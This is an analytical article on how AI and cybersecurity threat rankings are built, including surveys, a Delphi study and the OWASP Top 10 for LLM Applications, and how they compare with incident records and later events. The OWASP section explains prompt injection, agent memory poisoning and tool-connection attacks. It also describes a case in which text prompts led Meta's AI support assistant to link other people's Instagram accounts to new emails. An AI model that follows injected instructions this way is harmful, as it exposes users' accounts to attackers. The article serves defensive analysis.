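AI ranked 8th for 2026 but 30th on the two-year list, probably because the two questions worked differently. For 2026, each person had one vote, and AI needed only about 4% of the votes, or roughly 50 people, to rank 8th. The two-year list averages everyone's scores, so 50 worried people make little difference. The World Economic Forum suggests that AI ranked 30th because respondents see its harms as distant, or as part of other risks such as misinformation, but distance can't explain why AI ranked so much higher for 2026.

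KPMG's *2026 Cybersecurity & Technology Risk Survey* (2026) surveyed a narrower group, 310 security leaders at American organisations with revenue above $1 billion. The full report, *Balancing speed and safety* (2026), lists phishing, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a website or network) and ransomware as the most common attacks of the previous year. But the threat these leaders most anticipated over the next two to three years was AI-powered attacks.

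| Ranking | Who answered | What they judged | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noetel | 272 AI risk experts | Severity of 24 AI risks by 2030 | Three risks tied at 3.49 |
| World Economic Forum | Up to 1,302 people in its network | Severity of 33 global risks over two years | Geoeconomic confrontation |
| KPMG | 310 US security leaders | Cyber threats over two to three years | AI-powered attacks |

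These results are consistent because AI can be a security department's biggest new worry and still rank 30th on a list that includes war and recession.

### How the choice of respondents changes the result

The World Economic Forum and the consulting firm Accenture surveyed 804 business leaders in 92 countries for the Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), according to The Week's *Cyber-enabled fraud overtakes ransomware as CEOs' top concern WEF study* (2026). The roughly 100 chief executives among them ranked fraud and phishing first and AI vulnerabilities second. Security chiefs ranked ransomware first and supply chain disruption second, as they had the year before.

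Both groups may be right about the part of the business they see. A chief executive is an obvious person for a fraudster to impersonate, while a security chief has to restore the computers after a ransomware attack. But a combined ranking would depend on how many of each group the Forum happened to ask.

Experts on a particular AI risk have usually chosen to study it because it worries them. Noetel notes that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions. Letting experts rate only their own subjects may therefore have raised the scores for all 24 risks. But specialists aren't always the most worried group, since overreliance ranked higher when the whole panel voted.

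A harm can also look more common when survey respondents count what happened to people they know. In the World Economic Forum's cybersecurity survey, 73% said that fraud had personally affected them or someone in their network during 2025. Gallup found that about 6% of American adults lost money to scams that year. If the rate were the same among business leaders, a leader who would hear about the losses of 20 others would have a 73% chance of being a victim or knowing of one (1 − 0.94²¹). The survey's 73% covers all respondents, although SecurityWeek reported it as a figure for chief executives.

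### Recent news and last year's list

Geoeconomic confrontation rose eight places in the World Economic Forum's two-year ranking after a year of trade disputes. Economic downturn and inflation also rose eight places each, while critical change to Earth's natural systems fell seven. Most environmental risks fell in the two-year ranking, while the ten-year ranking stayed stable (World Economic Forum, *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years*, 2026).

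A trade war is real evidence about the next two years, so this change doesn't necessarily reflect a bias towards recent news. The environmental risks may have fallen in rank only because other risks overtook them, even if respondents were as worried about the environment as before. A change in rank doesn't show whether respondents overreacted or responded sensibly to new evidence, and whether earlier rankings came true is a separate question.

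Anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have already seen, would make rankings change too little. People in the Forum's network can read last year's list before they fill in the new survey. Inequality, unemployment, weak public infrastructure and infectious diseases kept the same places in the two-year ranking, which could be due to anchoring or steady opinion.

In the second and third rounds of the Delphi study, the experts found their earlier answers already filled in. This saved time, but it also let them keep a hasty first guess without any effort.

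Rewording a risk can also change its rank. In 2025 the World Economic Forum renamed "cyber espionage and warfare" as "cyber insecurity", which sounds much broader. The risk then entered the top ten for 2026, in 9th place. Only 3% of respondents, about 40 people, chose it, so the new name could easily account for the rise.

### When experts read the same reports

Asking more people helps less if they all rely on the same sources. If n people make errors with an average correlation of r, their average is only as precise as that of a smaller number of independent people:

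effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

In the Delphi study, 84 experts listed weapons and cyberattacks among their subjects. The published interval for their estimate of the probability of catastrophe, 15% to 28%, allows for differences between the experts but not for a mistake they all share. If their errors had a correlation of only 0.1, their average would be about as reliable as that of nine independent experts. Nobody has measured the actual correlation, and the Delphi method may increase it, because experts read each other's reasons between rounds. This can correct a misunderstood question, but it also makes agreement in the final round weaker evidence than it looks.

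A claim about ransomware, which spread widely in 2025, shows how easily a shared source can be wrong.

### The claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) examined 2,811 ransomware attacks from 2023 and 2024 and attributed 2,272 of them (80.83%) to "AI-enabled Threat Actors". Its summary changed this to "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". Two of the four authors worked at MIT's Sloan business school and two at Safe Security, which sells software for managing cyber risk.

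Siegel and colleagues reached the figure of 2,272 by counting every attack by eight ransomware groups they had classified as using AI, whether or not the group used AI in that attack. The total therefore depends heavily on how they classified a few large groups.

| Groups treated as using AI | Attacks | Share of all 2,811 |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 2,272 | 81% |
| All except LockBit | 1,457 | 52% |
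| All except LockBit and RansomHub | 909 | 32% |
| FunkSec only | 74 | 2.6% |

The evidence for the labels was poor. The paper cites reports by the US cybersecurity agency CISA for LockBit, RansomHub and two other groups, but security researcher Kevin Beaumont said those reports contained nothing about AI. For Akira, with 314 attacks, the paper cites an article warning that the group was "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025". A prediction about 2025 can't show how Akira carried out attacks in 2023 and 2024. The label for FunkSec is better supported, since the paper cites research by the security company Check Point that describes the group as powered by AI.

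Few readers noticed this. *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, September 2025) stated that AI had "powered" the 80.83% and called the figure comprehensive, real-world data. The Delphi panel began its first round the same month. There is no evidence that the claim affected the panel's answers, but experts on cyberattacks could well have seen it. The Delphi study lists Zeijlemaker as a contributor, but one person among 84 could hardly move an average.

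Beaumont publicly criticized the paper that autumn. He said companies that respond to cyberattacks still found the usual causes, such as stolen passwords and unpatched equipment at the edge of a network, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*. Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, mocked the paper's methods, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper and, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*, gave its blog post about the research a more neutral title.

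With the figure withdrawn, the share of ransomware groups that were using AI is unknown. It could be anywhere from a few percent to much higher.

### Who pays for the survey

Safe Security stood to gain from a large number, as do many of the companies that publish threat rankings. KPMG and Accenture advise companies on security. In *The risk has moved* (2026), Proofpoint, which sells security software, reported that 78% of security chiefs were concerned about generative AI, up 18 percentage points in a year. It surveyed 1,600 security chiefs in 16 markets, more than five times as many people as KPMG did. A sample that large keeps sampling error small, but the sponsor still chooses the questions and headlines.

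The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the academic Delphi study and reviewed its design, and two bank employees are among the contributors. Noetel says the bank did not influence the data or the analysis, which are public.

A figure from a source with a commercial interest should be checked, but it may still be correct. Siegel and colleagues at least published the names of the groups and the number of attacks by each, so outsiders could see how they had reached 80%. Many industry surveys report only the percentages.

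### Attempts and weaknesses are not harm

Security companies often count attempted attacks because those are what their products record. An email filter logs every message it blocks, but the company that sells it may never learn how much money a customer lost to a message that got through. Suppose scammers send 1,000 messages and 1% succeed, and the next year they use AI to send 10,000 and 0.1% succeed. A company counting attempts would report a tenfold increase, although there were ten victims each year.

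KPMG's figure that 83% of organisations saw more cyberattacks also needs careful reading, because 74% reported a slight increase and only 9% a significant one. Some of the additional attacks may have failed.

Counts of software vulnerabilities measure harm even less directly. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and most are never used. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that researchers had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities by the middle of that month, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploited only about 1.4% of the vulnerabilities recorded in 2026, a share that had barely changed.

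That low share still amounts to about 1,400 exploited flaws in 2026. If the share was the same in 2025, attackers exploited fewer than 700 flaws that year, so the number doubled along with the total. These figures don't measure how many victims there were, because a single flaw can expose one company or thousands. The vulnerability count also rises when a company uses AI to find a flaw and fixes it before anyone attacks, even though the fix reduces the danger.

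The World Economic Forum reports that 87% of respondents to its cybersecurity survey identified AI vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025. The chart behind this figure shows whether respondents thought each risk had increased or decreased. If that was the question, 87% is the share who saw an increase, not a measure of how fast the risk grew. A risk that nearly everyone thought had risen slightly would rank above one that only half thought had risen, even if that half thought it had doubled.

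### What practitioners know

Security staff know about attacks that never reach a newspaper or a public database. BCG, a consulting firm, and the research company GLG surveyed 302 security chiefs in March 2026. Roughly a third of them, about 100, said that AI-enabled attacks had caused their companies significant operational or financial damage in the previous 12 months. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms and found two entries for the year to October 2025.

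The comparison is rough, because BCG's survey covered a later period and more than one industry. BCG also sells advice on these risks, and a security chief may have to guess whether an attacker used AI. But wrong guesses would have to be very common to explain the whole gap by themselves. If nine in ten of those companies were wrong about AI, about ten would be left, still more than the database found.

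The ransomware case also supports asking practitioners. Beaumont could recognise the 80% as implausible because he responds to these attacks for a living, and most readers lacked that experience. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software weaknesses, lets practitioners vote on part of its best-known list because its data can miss newer problems. Even good practitioner evidence needs regular updating, though, because Beaumont's description applies to 2025 and attackers have had better AI tools since then.

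Practitioners' answers about the past year deserve more weight than their predictions. The security leaders KPMG surveyed were describing attacks their own teams had dealt with when they named phishing and ransomware as common, but news, conferences and salespeople could also have shaped their prediction that AI-powered attacks were the threat to come. Researchers could make answers about the past year more useful by asking how many successful attacks each company had, what those attacks cost, and what evidence investigators found that the attacker had used AI.

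## Threat rankings checked against recorded incidents

Researchers rarely check threat rankings against recorded incidents. Lambros and Wilson (2026) did so for the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, which Lambros co-leads and Wilson founded. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software weaknesses, also publishes this list of security risks in applications built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Companies use the list to decide which defences to pay for and test. The paper, *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compares the vote behind the 2026 list with several thousand public records.

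### The vote and the records

About 29 practitioners scored 20 candidate risks by importance, and Lambros and Wilson turned the scores into a median rank for each risk. Ten candidates came from the 2025 list, six were new, and four were narrower risks that the project folded into broader ones. Hundreds of people may have helped to write the list, but its publicity made the survey sound larger than it was. OWASP (2026) credited "hundreds of AI security experts" with contributing, and the security company Invicti, in its blog post *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), wrote of "the judgment of hundreds of practitioners".

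Lambros and Wilson collected 7,714 records and could label 6,639 of them. Of the labeled records, 6,297 come from three public databases of software vulnerabilities and 342 from the AIAAIC Repository, the hand-edited collection of AI harms. About 95% of the "incidents" are therefore software flaws, which under the OECD's definitions are mostly closer to hazards than incidents.

Three language models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) read each record and assigned it to one of the 20 risks or marked it "out of scope". The models made mistakes, so a person checked a sample, and Lambros and Wilson used the results to correct the counts. In simplified form:

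real cases ≈ records with the label × share of those labels that are right ÷ share of real cases the models found

If the models label 100 records as data leaks, 80% of those labels are right, and the models find half of all leaks, the corrected number is 100 × 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 160. The share of correct labels ranged from 93% for prompt injection to 13% for weaknesses in vector stores, the databases a model searches for relevant text. The full statistical model also accounts for the uncertainty in these shares, so it gives each risk a range of plausible ranks.

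The correction for the 342 harm records is based on much less evidence. Nobody checked the accuracy of their labels, so the model started from an average of 50%. For 16 of the 20 risks, nobody had measured what share of harm cases the classifier found either, and the model used an assumed value of about 1%. By the simplified formula, one harm record could then represent about 50 cases (0.5 ÷ 0.01).

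Lambros and Wilson also give two accounts of the records that fit none of the 20 risks. In one, the three models marked 2,394 records as out of scope, such as those about biased hiring tools and facial recognition mistakes. In the other, the classifier behind the 2026 ranking never used the out-of-scope option, although about 38% of the checked sample fit none of the risks. The classifier put too many records into a few categories, including misinformation. Lambros and Wilson report that this changed the size of some counts but not their order.

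### How well the two rankings agree

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which compares the agreement two people reach with the agreement they would reach by chance:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people each sort 20 risks into a top ten and a bottom ten. By chance they would agree on half. If they agree on 12, kappa is (0.6 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.2, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Lambros and Wilson used a weighted version, which treats a small disagreement as less serious than a large one.

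The kappa for agreement between the two rankings was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so they may agree anywhere from no better than chance to moderately well. The comparison covers only 17 of the 20 risks, because the records for the other three came almost entirely from one kind of database.

A low kappa doesn't show that the experts were wrong, because errors in the ranking based on recorded incidents also push kappa towards zero. In that ranking, most risks had plausible ranks spanning ten or more of the 20 places, so even a panel that knew the true order could have scored badly against it.

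The table lists the five largest disagreements, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Risk | Rank by vote | Rank by records |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) |
| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) |
| Weaponised use of language models | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) |
| Poisoning of an agent's memory | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) |
| Attacks through an agent's tool connections | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) |

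The intervals overlap for the last three, so those disagreements are less certain. Lambros and Wilson explain each of the five disagreements, and their explanations reduce to four causes.

### Defences that work

In a prompt injection, someone puts instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. Lambros and Wilson argue that few successful attacks become public because companies actively defend against them. The same argument appears in the published list, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti goes further, writing that "low incident counts mean the defenses are working".

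Attempts are common. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for software that detects these attacks, analyses 30,552 distinct injections from real use between September 2025 and September 2026. Attackers also kept trying new combinations of method, placement and goal throughout 2026. But many attempts and few records don't prove that defences work. A million attempts would produce 10 database records if 0.01% succeeded and 10% of the successes were recorded, but also if 1% succeeded and 0.1% of the successes were recorded. There would be 100 real cases in the first scenario and 10,000 in the second.

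Three weeks after the list came out, Lambros explained in RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026) why vulnerability databases can miss prompt injections. These databases record a specific flaw in a specific version of a product. In a prompt injection, the model works as its developers built it to, but acts on untrusted text. Often there is no patch to release, and no vendor agrees that anything is broken.

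*Whose Risks Count?* describes an April 2026 case in which hackers used simple text prompts to get Meta's AI support assistant to link other people's Instagram accounts to new email addresses. The affected accounts included the former Obama White House account. The case is in the AI Incident Database, but it fits poorly in a list of software vulnerabilities because users had no faulty version of a product to replace.

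Data leaks also count against the defence explanation, because companies work hard to prevent them too, yet the disclosure of sensitive information ranks near the top in both the vote and the records. A leak caused by a software flaw is easy to record as a vulnerability, which favours Lambros's later explanation. Measuring how often injections succeed against systems in ordinary use would be a better test of the two explanations.

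### Threats too new to have records

Practitioners ranked memory poisoning 4th and attacks through tool connections 7th, but there were almost no records of either. Memory poisoning means planting false information in the notes an AI agent keeps between sessions. Attacks through tool connections exploit the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking a model to outside tools and data. Lambros and Wilson say these threats are too new to have produced many records, and that expert judgment should count for more when a list is meant to warn people.

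That is reasonable, since warnings should come before anyone is harmed. But anyone can defend a mistaken prediction by saying the threat is still new. If that explanation is right, records of both attacks should increase noticeably over the next few editions. If they don't, either the experts overrated these threats or the databases can't record them.

The classifier may also have failed to recognise incidents involving AI agents. Lambros and Wilson tested it on 46 such incidents collected by another OWASP group, and it reproduced only 26% of the labels. This modest agreement casts doubt on the part of the ranking that concerns agents, although they call it corroboration. The classifier could easily give a record of memory poisoning an older label. According to Invicti, the published list now treats instructions that persist in memory as part of prompt injection.

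### Categories that overlap

A deepfake video of a politician can count as misinformation because it is false, or as weaponised use because someone made it to do damage. It can also count as a "cross-modal safety bypass", another of the 20 risks, because the attack uses video. Human reviewers also had trouble choosing between these labels, so each count depends partly on which label the classifier tends to assign.

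Prompt injection has a similar problem. Attackers often extract a system's hidden instructions to write a better injection, and one record may describe both steps. Only 31% of the records labelled as exposure of hidden instructions had the right label, and some of the rest were probably prompt injections.

Lambros and Wilson attribute the 863 records of weaponised use to a broad definition that includes disinformation, deepfakes and other fake media. But there are only 342 harm records in total, so at least 521 of the 863 (60%) must come from the vulnerability databases. If cases of fake media and disinformation come from the harm records, the broad definition can't be the main reason for the count.

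They also say that misinformation ranks high because AIAAIC contains so many deepfakes and other AI-generated disinformation. But 863 records were only enough to put weaponised use 8th, so 342 or fewer could hardly put misinformation 2nd on their own. Either the model scaled them up a great deal, or the classifier filed many software flaws under misinformation. In both cases, the high rank is probably due in large part to the method.

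### Different ideas of what counts

According to Infosecurity Magazine, the published list defines misinformation as model output that is wrong or unsupported but looks credible enough to influence a decision. Practitioners who voted on this risk were probably thinking of chatbots that invent facts, but the incident records include deepfakes that people made to deceive. Practitioners could therefore be right that chatbot mistakes are a middling security risk, even if deepfakes are very common.

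The published list nevertheless presents the gap as evidence about models' mistakes. Its writers warn that a model's mistaken answer can lead to a mistaken action, and they conclude from the records that this happens more often than the voters assumed, according to Invicti. Deepfake records can't support that conclusion because they don't show how often a model's mistake led to a harmful action.

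As with other threat rankings, the vote also reflects how bad an attack could be, while the records only show frequency. A security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs contrasted practitioners' worries with incident data that show what has caused real-world harm. That description fits the 342 harm records much better than the other 6,297, which describe flaws. If attackers exploited those flaws at the same rate as all vulnerabilities recorded in 2026, about 1.4%, then about 90 of them led to an attack.

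### What "robust" means here

Lambros and Wilson conclude that the agreement is weak but that "the expert ranking is robust". To test this, they had four language models relabel a sample of records and compared their accuracy with the original classifier's. On a measure that weights every category equally, the original scored 0.863 and the four models scored between 0.69 and 0.74.

This shows that the order of risks in the records doesn't depend much on which of these classifiers labels them, but not that the experts' ranking is right, because the experts voted without using a classifier. Three of the four models were the ones that had labelled the corpus, and none of the four was a leading model by August 2026.

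All these tests rely on the judgment of one reviewer, the project's author, who decided the correct label for 1,200 records. The reviewer labelled each record before seeing the models' answers and disagreed with their consensus on about 900 (75%). The final labels differed from the consensus on only 553. The reviewer therefore seems to have accepted the models' answer after seeing it in roughly 350 cases, so the answer key is not fully independent of the models.

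Lambros and Wilson had an interest in the list passing the test, and Wilson is an executive at Exabeam, a security company. But they reported the weak agreement prominently, fixed the main rules before seeing the results, and published the reviewer's labels so that others can redo the analysis. They also say a second, independent reviewer should check the labels.

### Three-quarters vote, one-quarter data

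Lambros and Wilson gave the vote 75% of the weight in their final ranking and the records 25%. They reasoned that the list is a product of practitioners' consensus and that the records are noisy. Those reasons support giving the vote more weight, but they don't explain the choice of 75% over 60% or 90%.

The order of these threats depends on how much weight the vote gets. In a simplified version that averages ranks, prompt injection scores 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75 and misinformation scores 0.75 × 13 + 0.25 × 2 = 10.25, with lower scores ranking higher. With equal weights, the scores are 6.5 and 7.5. Misinformation moves ahead if the vote's weight falls below about 45%.

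Statistics has a standard rule for combining two independent, unbiased estimates of the same quantity. Each estimate gets less weight the larger its error:

weight of the vote = error variance of the records ÷ (error variance of the records + error variance of the vote)

By this rule, giving the vote 75% of the weight is correct if the records' error variance is three times the vote's. The published intervals give a rough idea of the errors, and they imply different weights for prompt injection and misinformation. For prompt injection, the interval is one place wide in the vote and 14 in the records, so the vote should get more than 99% of the weight. For misinformation, it is seven places wide in the vote and four in the records, so the vote should get only about 25%.

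This calculation can't be used to build a better list, because the intervals leave out errors of definition, such as counting deepfakes as chatbot mistakes. The rule also requires both sources to estimate the same quantity, but one estimates importance and the other frequency. Estimating total damage would mean multiplying frequency by severity instead of averaging a count with a vote.

The incident records changed little at the top of the ranking. Prompt injection stayed first on the published list, and misinformation rose only from 9th to 7th. Lambros and Wilson couldn't use the records for three of the ten risks, including one that rose from 10th to 6th, so they relied on the vote alone for those.

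### What developers warn about

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, compared incidents with the warnings developers publish with their models. In July 2024 they collected 461,181 model cards (documents that describe a model and its limits) from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections had no real content, mostly because the developer had not filled in the template. The remaining sections contained 37,401 mentions of risks.

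Rao and colleagues sorted these mentions into the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of 967 risks from 43 published frameworks. They did the same for 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database.

| Category | Developers' warnings | Researchers' lists | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
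| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Bias, toxic content and technical failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers have a blind spot for malicious use and misinformation. The evidence is thin for researchers. Malicious use makes up 17% of the researchers' risks and 22% of incidents, but labelling could explain much of that gap, because people labelled the risks and GPT-4o labelled the incidents. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the researchers' 967 risks, it wrongly labelled 32 of them, about 3%, as malicious use.

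The gap for developers is much larger, but a model card is more like a product label than a ranking of threats. Someone who shares a speech-recognition model has good reason to warn about errors on unfamiliar accents and little reason to mention investment fraud. Developers also copy each other's cards. Only 2,672 cards had unique risk sections, so a few widely copied sections could account for much of the 81%.

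The incident shares also depend on the database. In the AI Incident Database, fraud (15%) and disinformation or surveillance (7%) make up nearly all malicious use, leaving almost nothing for cyberattacks and weapons. In *RiskNet* (2026), a larger dataset built from news and sorted into similar categories, cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm make up 18% of incidents and fraud makes up 12%. Checking the threat rankings against *RiskNet* could therefore have revealed a blind spot for cyberattacks instead.

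Social, economic and environmental harm shows the opposite gap, making up 18% of the risks researchers identify but 4% of recorded incidents. Rao and colleagues think researchers are looking ahead, because these harms develop slowly and rarely make the news. This explanation resembles the argument about new threats to agents, but it is harder to check because the databases may never record a slow harm, even after it has happened.

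### What companies tell investors

American securities law requires listed companies to describe the risks a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* used these filings to see which AI risks companies acknowledge. The researchers matched 1,901 incidents to the filings of the companies that supplied or used the AI system involved. They checked whether the company named that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing.

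| Type of incident | Share whose risk type the company never disclosed |
|---|---|
| System failures, including errors and security flaws | 33% |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 42% |
| Harm to society, such as disinformation and concentration of power | 98% |
| All incidents | 50% |

A company that names many risks will match more incidents by luck. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents 1,000 times. Companies had disclosed the risk type beforehand for 1% of the incidents that harmed society, compared with the 29% expected by chance.

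The 98% figure for harm to society depends partly on how finely the researchers divided the risks. When they repeated the match with seven broad categories instead of 24 narrow ones, it fell to 58%, still above the figure for system failures, which stayed at 33%. The broad categories group disinformation with cyberattacks and fraud, which companies disclose much more often.

A company may know about a risk and still leave it out of its filings, because filings describe threats to the company, and a deepfake advertisement on Facebook mainly harms the people it deceives. Deliberate misuse makes up only 8% of the study's 1,901 incidents, compared with 43% in the merged databases, mostly because records of misuse often don't name a company.

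Companies rarely start to disclose an AI risk because of their own experience. Companies in the sample began to disclose a type of AI risk 972 times, and only 6% of these first disclosures followed an incident of that type at the same company in the previous year. Most of them (94%) came in 2023 or later, after ChatGPT's release. At the end of 2022, one company in the sample disclosed the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks and weapons. By the third quarter of 2026, 45% of the companies did. General attention to AI seems to explain the increase in disclosures better than the companies' own incidents do.

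### Where the three comparisons agree

In all three comparisons, people who build, secure or sell AI systems pay more attention to failures of those systems than to other people using AI to harm the public. OWASP's voters ranked weaponised use 17th out of 20. Malicious use makes up 4% of developers' warnings but 22% of incidents. Companies disclosed the risk of most system failures but almost never disclosed the risk of disinformation.

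These three studies are not fully independent confirmations. Lambros and Wilson and *Whose Risks Count?* both drew on AIAAIC. *Whose Risks Count?* also shares the AI Incident Database, the MIT categories and one author with the catalog. Language models did most of the labelling in all three studies, and many of the events that the researchers treated as real-world harm were ones journalists had chosen to cover.

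People who write a threat list may know about harms such as deepfakes and still leave them out. A security team can't fix a deepfake that a stranger made with someone else's software, so deepfakes may reasonably rank low on a list meant to guide that team. Noetel's panel, which judged harm more broadly, ranked false information near the top, along with weapons and cyberattacks.

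## Forecasts compared with what happened

A threat ranking should warn of harms before they happen, so it can be tested only once some of those harms have had time to appear. In February 2019, 31 people met for two days at University College London to rank crimes that AI might make possible over the next 15 years. The organisers published the results in 2020.

### The London ranking of AI crimes

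Fourteen participants were academics, ten came from government, the police and defence, and seven came from companies. They worked in small mixed groups and rated each crime on the harm it would do, the criminal's profit, how achievable it was and how hard it would be to defeat. Profit could mean spreading terror or ruining a reputation as well as making money. Each group placed the crimes on a grid with few spaces at either end, so it had to save extreme ratings for the crimes that stood out.

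The organisers averaged the ratings and combined them:

severity = the smaller of (achievability + difficulty of defeat) and (harm + profit)

The first sum represents how likely the crime is to succeed, and the second how harmful it would be. For example, a hypothetical crime with sums of 0.8 and 1.7 would have a severity of 0.8, even if it were more harmful. Six crimes made up the top group.

| Crime | What had happened by late 2026 |
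|---|---|
| Audio and video impersonation (ranked first) | Fraudsters use it against families and companies |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | No publicly known terrorist attack |
| Tailored phishing | Probably common, but victims can rarely tell |
| Disrupting AI-controlled systems | Hackers have manipulated AI assistants, but there is no publicly known case of the power cuts the groups imagined |
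| Large-scale blackmail | 1,764 extortion complaints to the FBI mentioned AI in 2025 |
| AI-authored fake news | Common, with little evidence about its effects |

The forecast of impersonation was the clearest success. The groups rated it lower for profit than for its other qualities because they expected individuals to be easier targets than institutions. But in January 2024, according to the consulting firm Deloitte, an employee of a Hong Kong firm sent fraudsters $25 million after a video call in which her chief financial officer and colleagues were deepfakes.

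The groups also imagined criminals posing as someone's child to get money from elderly parents. That crime exists too, but it accounts for a tiny share of the losses in the FBI's AI complaints. Most of the losses come from investment fraud. Some investment fraud uses impersonation, such as fabricated videos of celebrities, but some is closer to what the groups called "snake oil", the sale of fraudulent services using false claims about AI. The groups ranked snake oil in the middle.

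Driverless cars were not yet available in 2019 but now cover well over 100 million miles a year in the United States, so the opportunity exists. The groups thought terrorists would value them because one person could carry out several attacks without recruiting drivers. But a terrorist can already do great damage with an ordinary van, and the severity formula does not account for whether a simpler method would work as well. The 15-year forecast runs until 2034, so it is too early to call it wrong.

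The most serious gap is sexual deepfakes of ordinary people, which were not among the crimes the organisers described. Participants tended to rate crimes against individuals low because they worried more about threats that one criminal could direct at many people. They put AI-assisted stalking in the bottom group for this reason. But a crime against one person at a time can become common if many people commit it, and UNICEF's survey of children suggests this has happened with sexual deepfakes.

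The news also influenced the discussion. During the workshop, a story broke about a text generator that its makers thought might be too dangerous to release, and the organisers took it as support for rating AI-authored fake news highly. They acknowledged that worries at the time about election interference and disinformation had shaped the results.

### Election deepfakes, two years late

Those worries grew before the 2024 elections. That January, the World Economic Forum published a survey in which respondents ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years.

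American political campaigns spent very little on AI-generated ads in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, detected less than $50,000 of such spending, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), citing the journalism institute Poynter, reports that spending has increased more than 3,000 times since 2024. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party were behind 90% of the 2026 ads.

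A ratio that large depends on a very small starting figure. If the trackers had missed $1 million of AI ads in 2024, the ratio would be below 200. They also looked harder in 2026, when they first published a running count. Ad spending also leaves out deception spread without buying ads, such as the robocall that imitated President Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024. The 2024 figure is therefore weak evidence that the warnings were wrong, though the growth since then is too large for better tracking alone to explain.

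| Ads found by | Number of ads | Spending | Share with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May 2026 | 33 | $19.7 million | 48% |
| 4 September 2026 | 164 | $80 million | Not given |
| 11 October 2026 | 220 | $137 million | Under 30% |

The first row comes from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and the second from its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). Rogelberg reports the figures in the last row.

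The share of AI ads with disclaimers falls in the table, which could be a result of the search method rather than of campaigns becoming less honest about AI. In May the researchers found ads by searching for AI disclaimers, following news reports and watching for obvious deepfakes. Their staff had only just begun to check other ads. Searching for disclaimers mostly finds ads that have them, so the share would fall as the search widened.

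For the same reason, "more than 70% undisclosed" is probably too low. If 66 of the 220 ads had a disclaimer, and the researchers found all such ads but only half of the others, there would really be 66 ads with a disclaimer and 308 without, making 82% undisclosed. *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) links the missing disclosures to a patchwork of state laws. There are no federal rules on AI in political ads (Dale Leal, 2026, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*). Most of these ads will therefore never appear in crime figures, although the London workshop had classed fake videos of public figures as a crime.

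### From use to effect

Ads made with AI don't always deceive people. Some campaigns used AI to replace stock footage, such as a handshake. In the Texas Senate race, Ken Paxton's campaign showed an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue about God and gender. The total includes both kinds of ad. Outside paid advertising, AI-generated political videos mainly served as jokes and sources of income, according to research from late 2025 summarised in Ground News' *AI-generated political videos are more about memes and money*.

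AI ads were also a small part of what voters saw. In the two weeks to 11 October, advertisers spent $463 million on Senate races alone, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). That is more than three times the spending on AI ads that the researchers had found for the whole campaign.

None of these figures measures an effect on voters. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan Media Project, told Rogelberg that a false ad may influence even people who know it is AI-generated, and that others may stop believing anything. Both risks are plausible, but the spending data can't test them. Comparing the results of races with and without AI ads wouldn't help much either, because campaigns spend most on close races and run many other ads at the same time.

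Campaigns were using deepfakes by 2026, as predicted, but the prediction that deepfakes would change election results remains untested. An experiment could isolate a deepfake's effect on votes, but it would have to be large. If researchers showed a fabricated ad to 1,000 voters and an honest one to another 1,000, and opinion was roughly evenly split, chance alone could make the groups differ by about 4 percentage points. The study would probably miss the effect of an ad that changed one vote in a hundred, which is enough to decide a close election.

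### Deloitte's $40 billion

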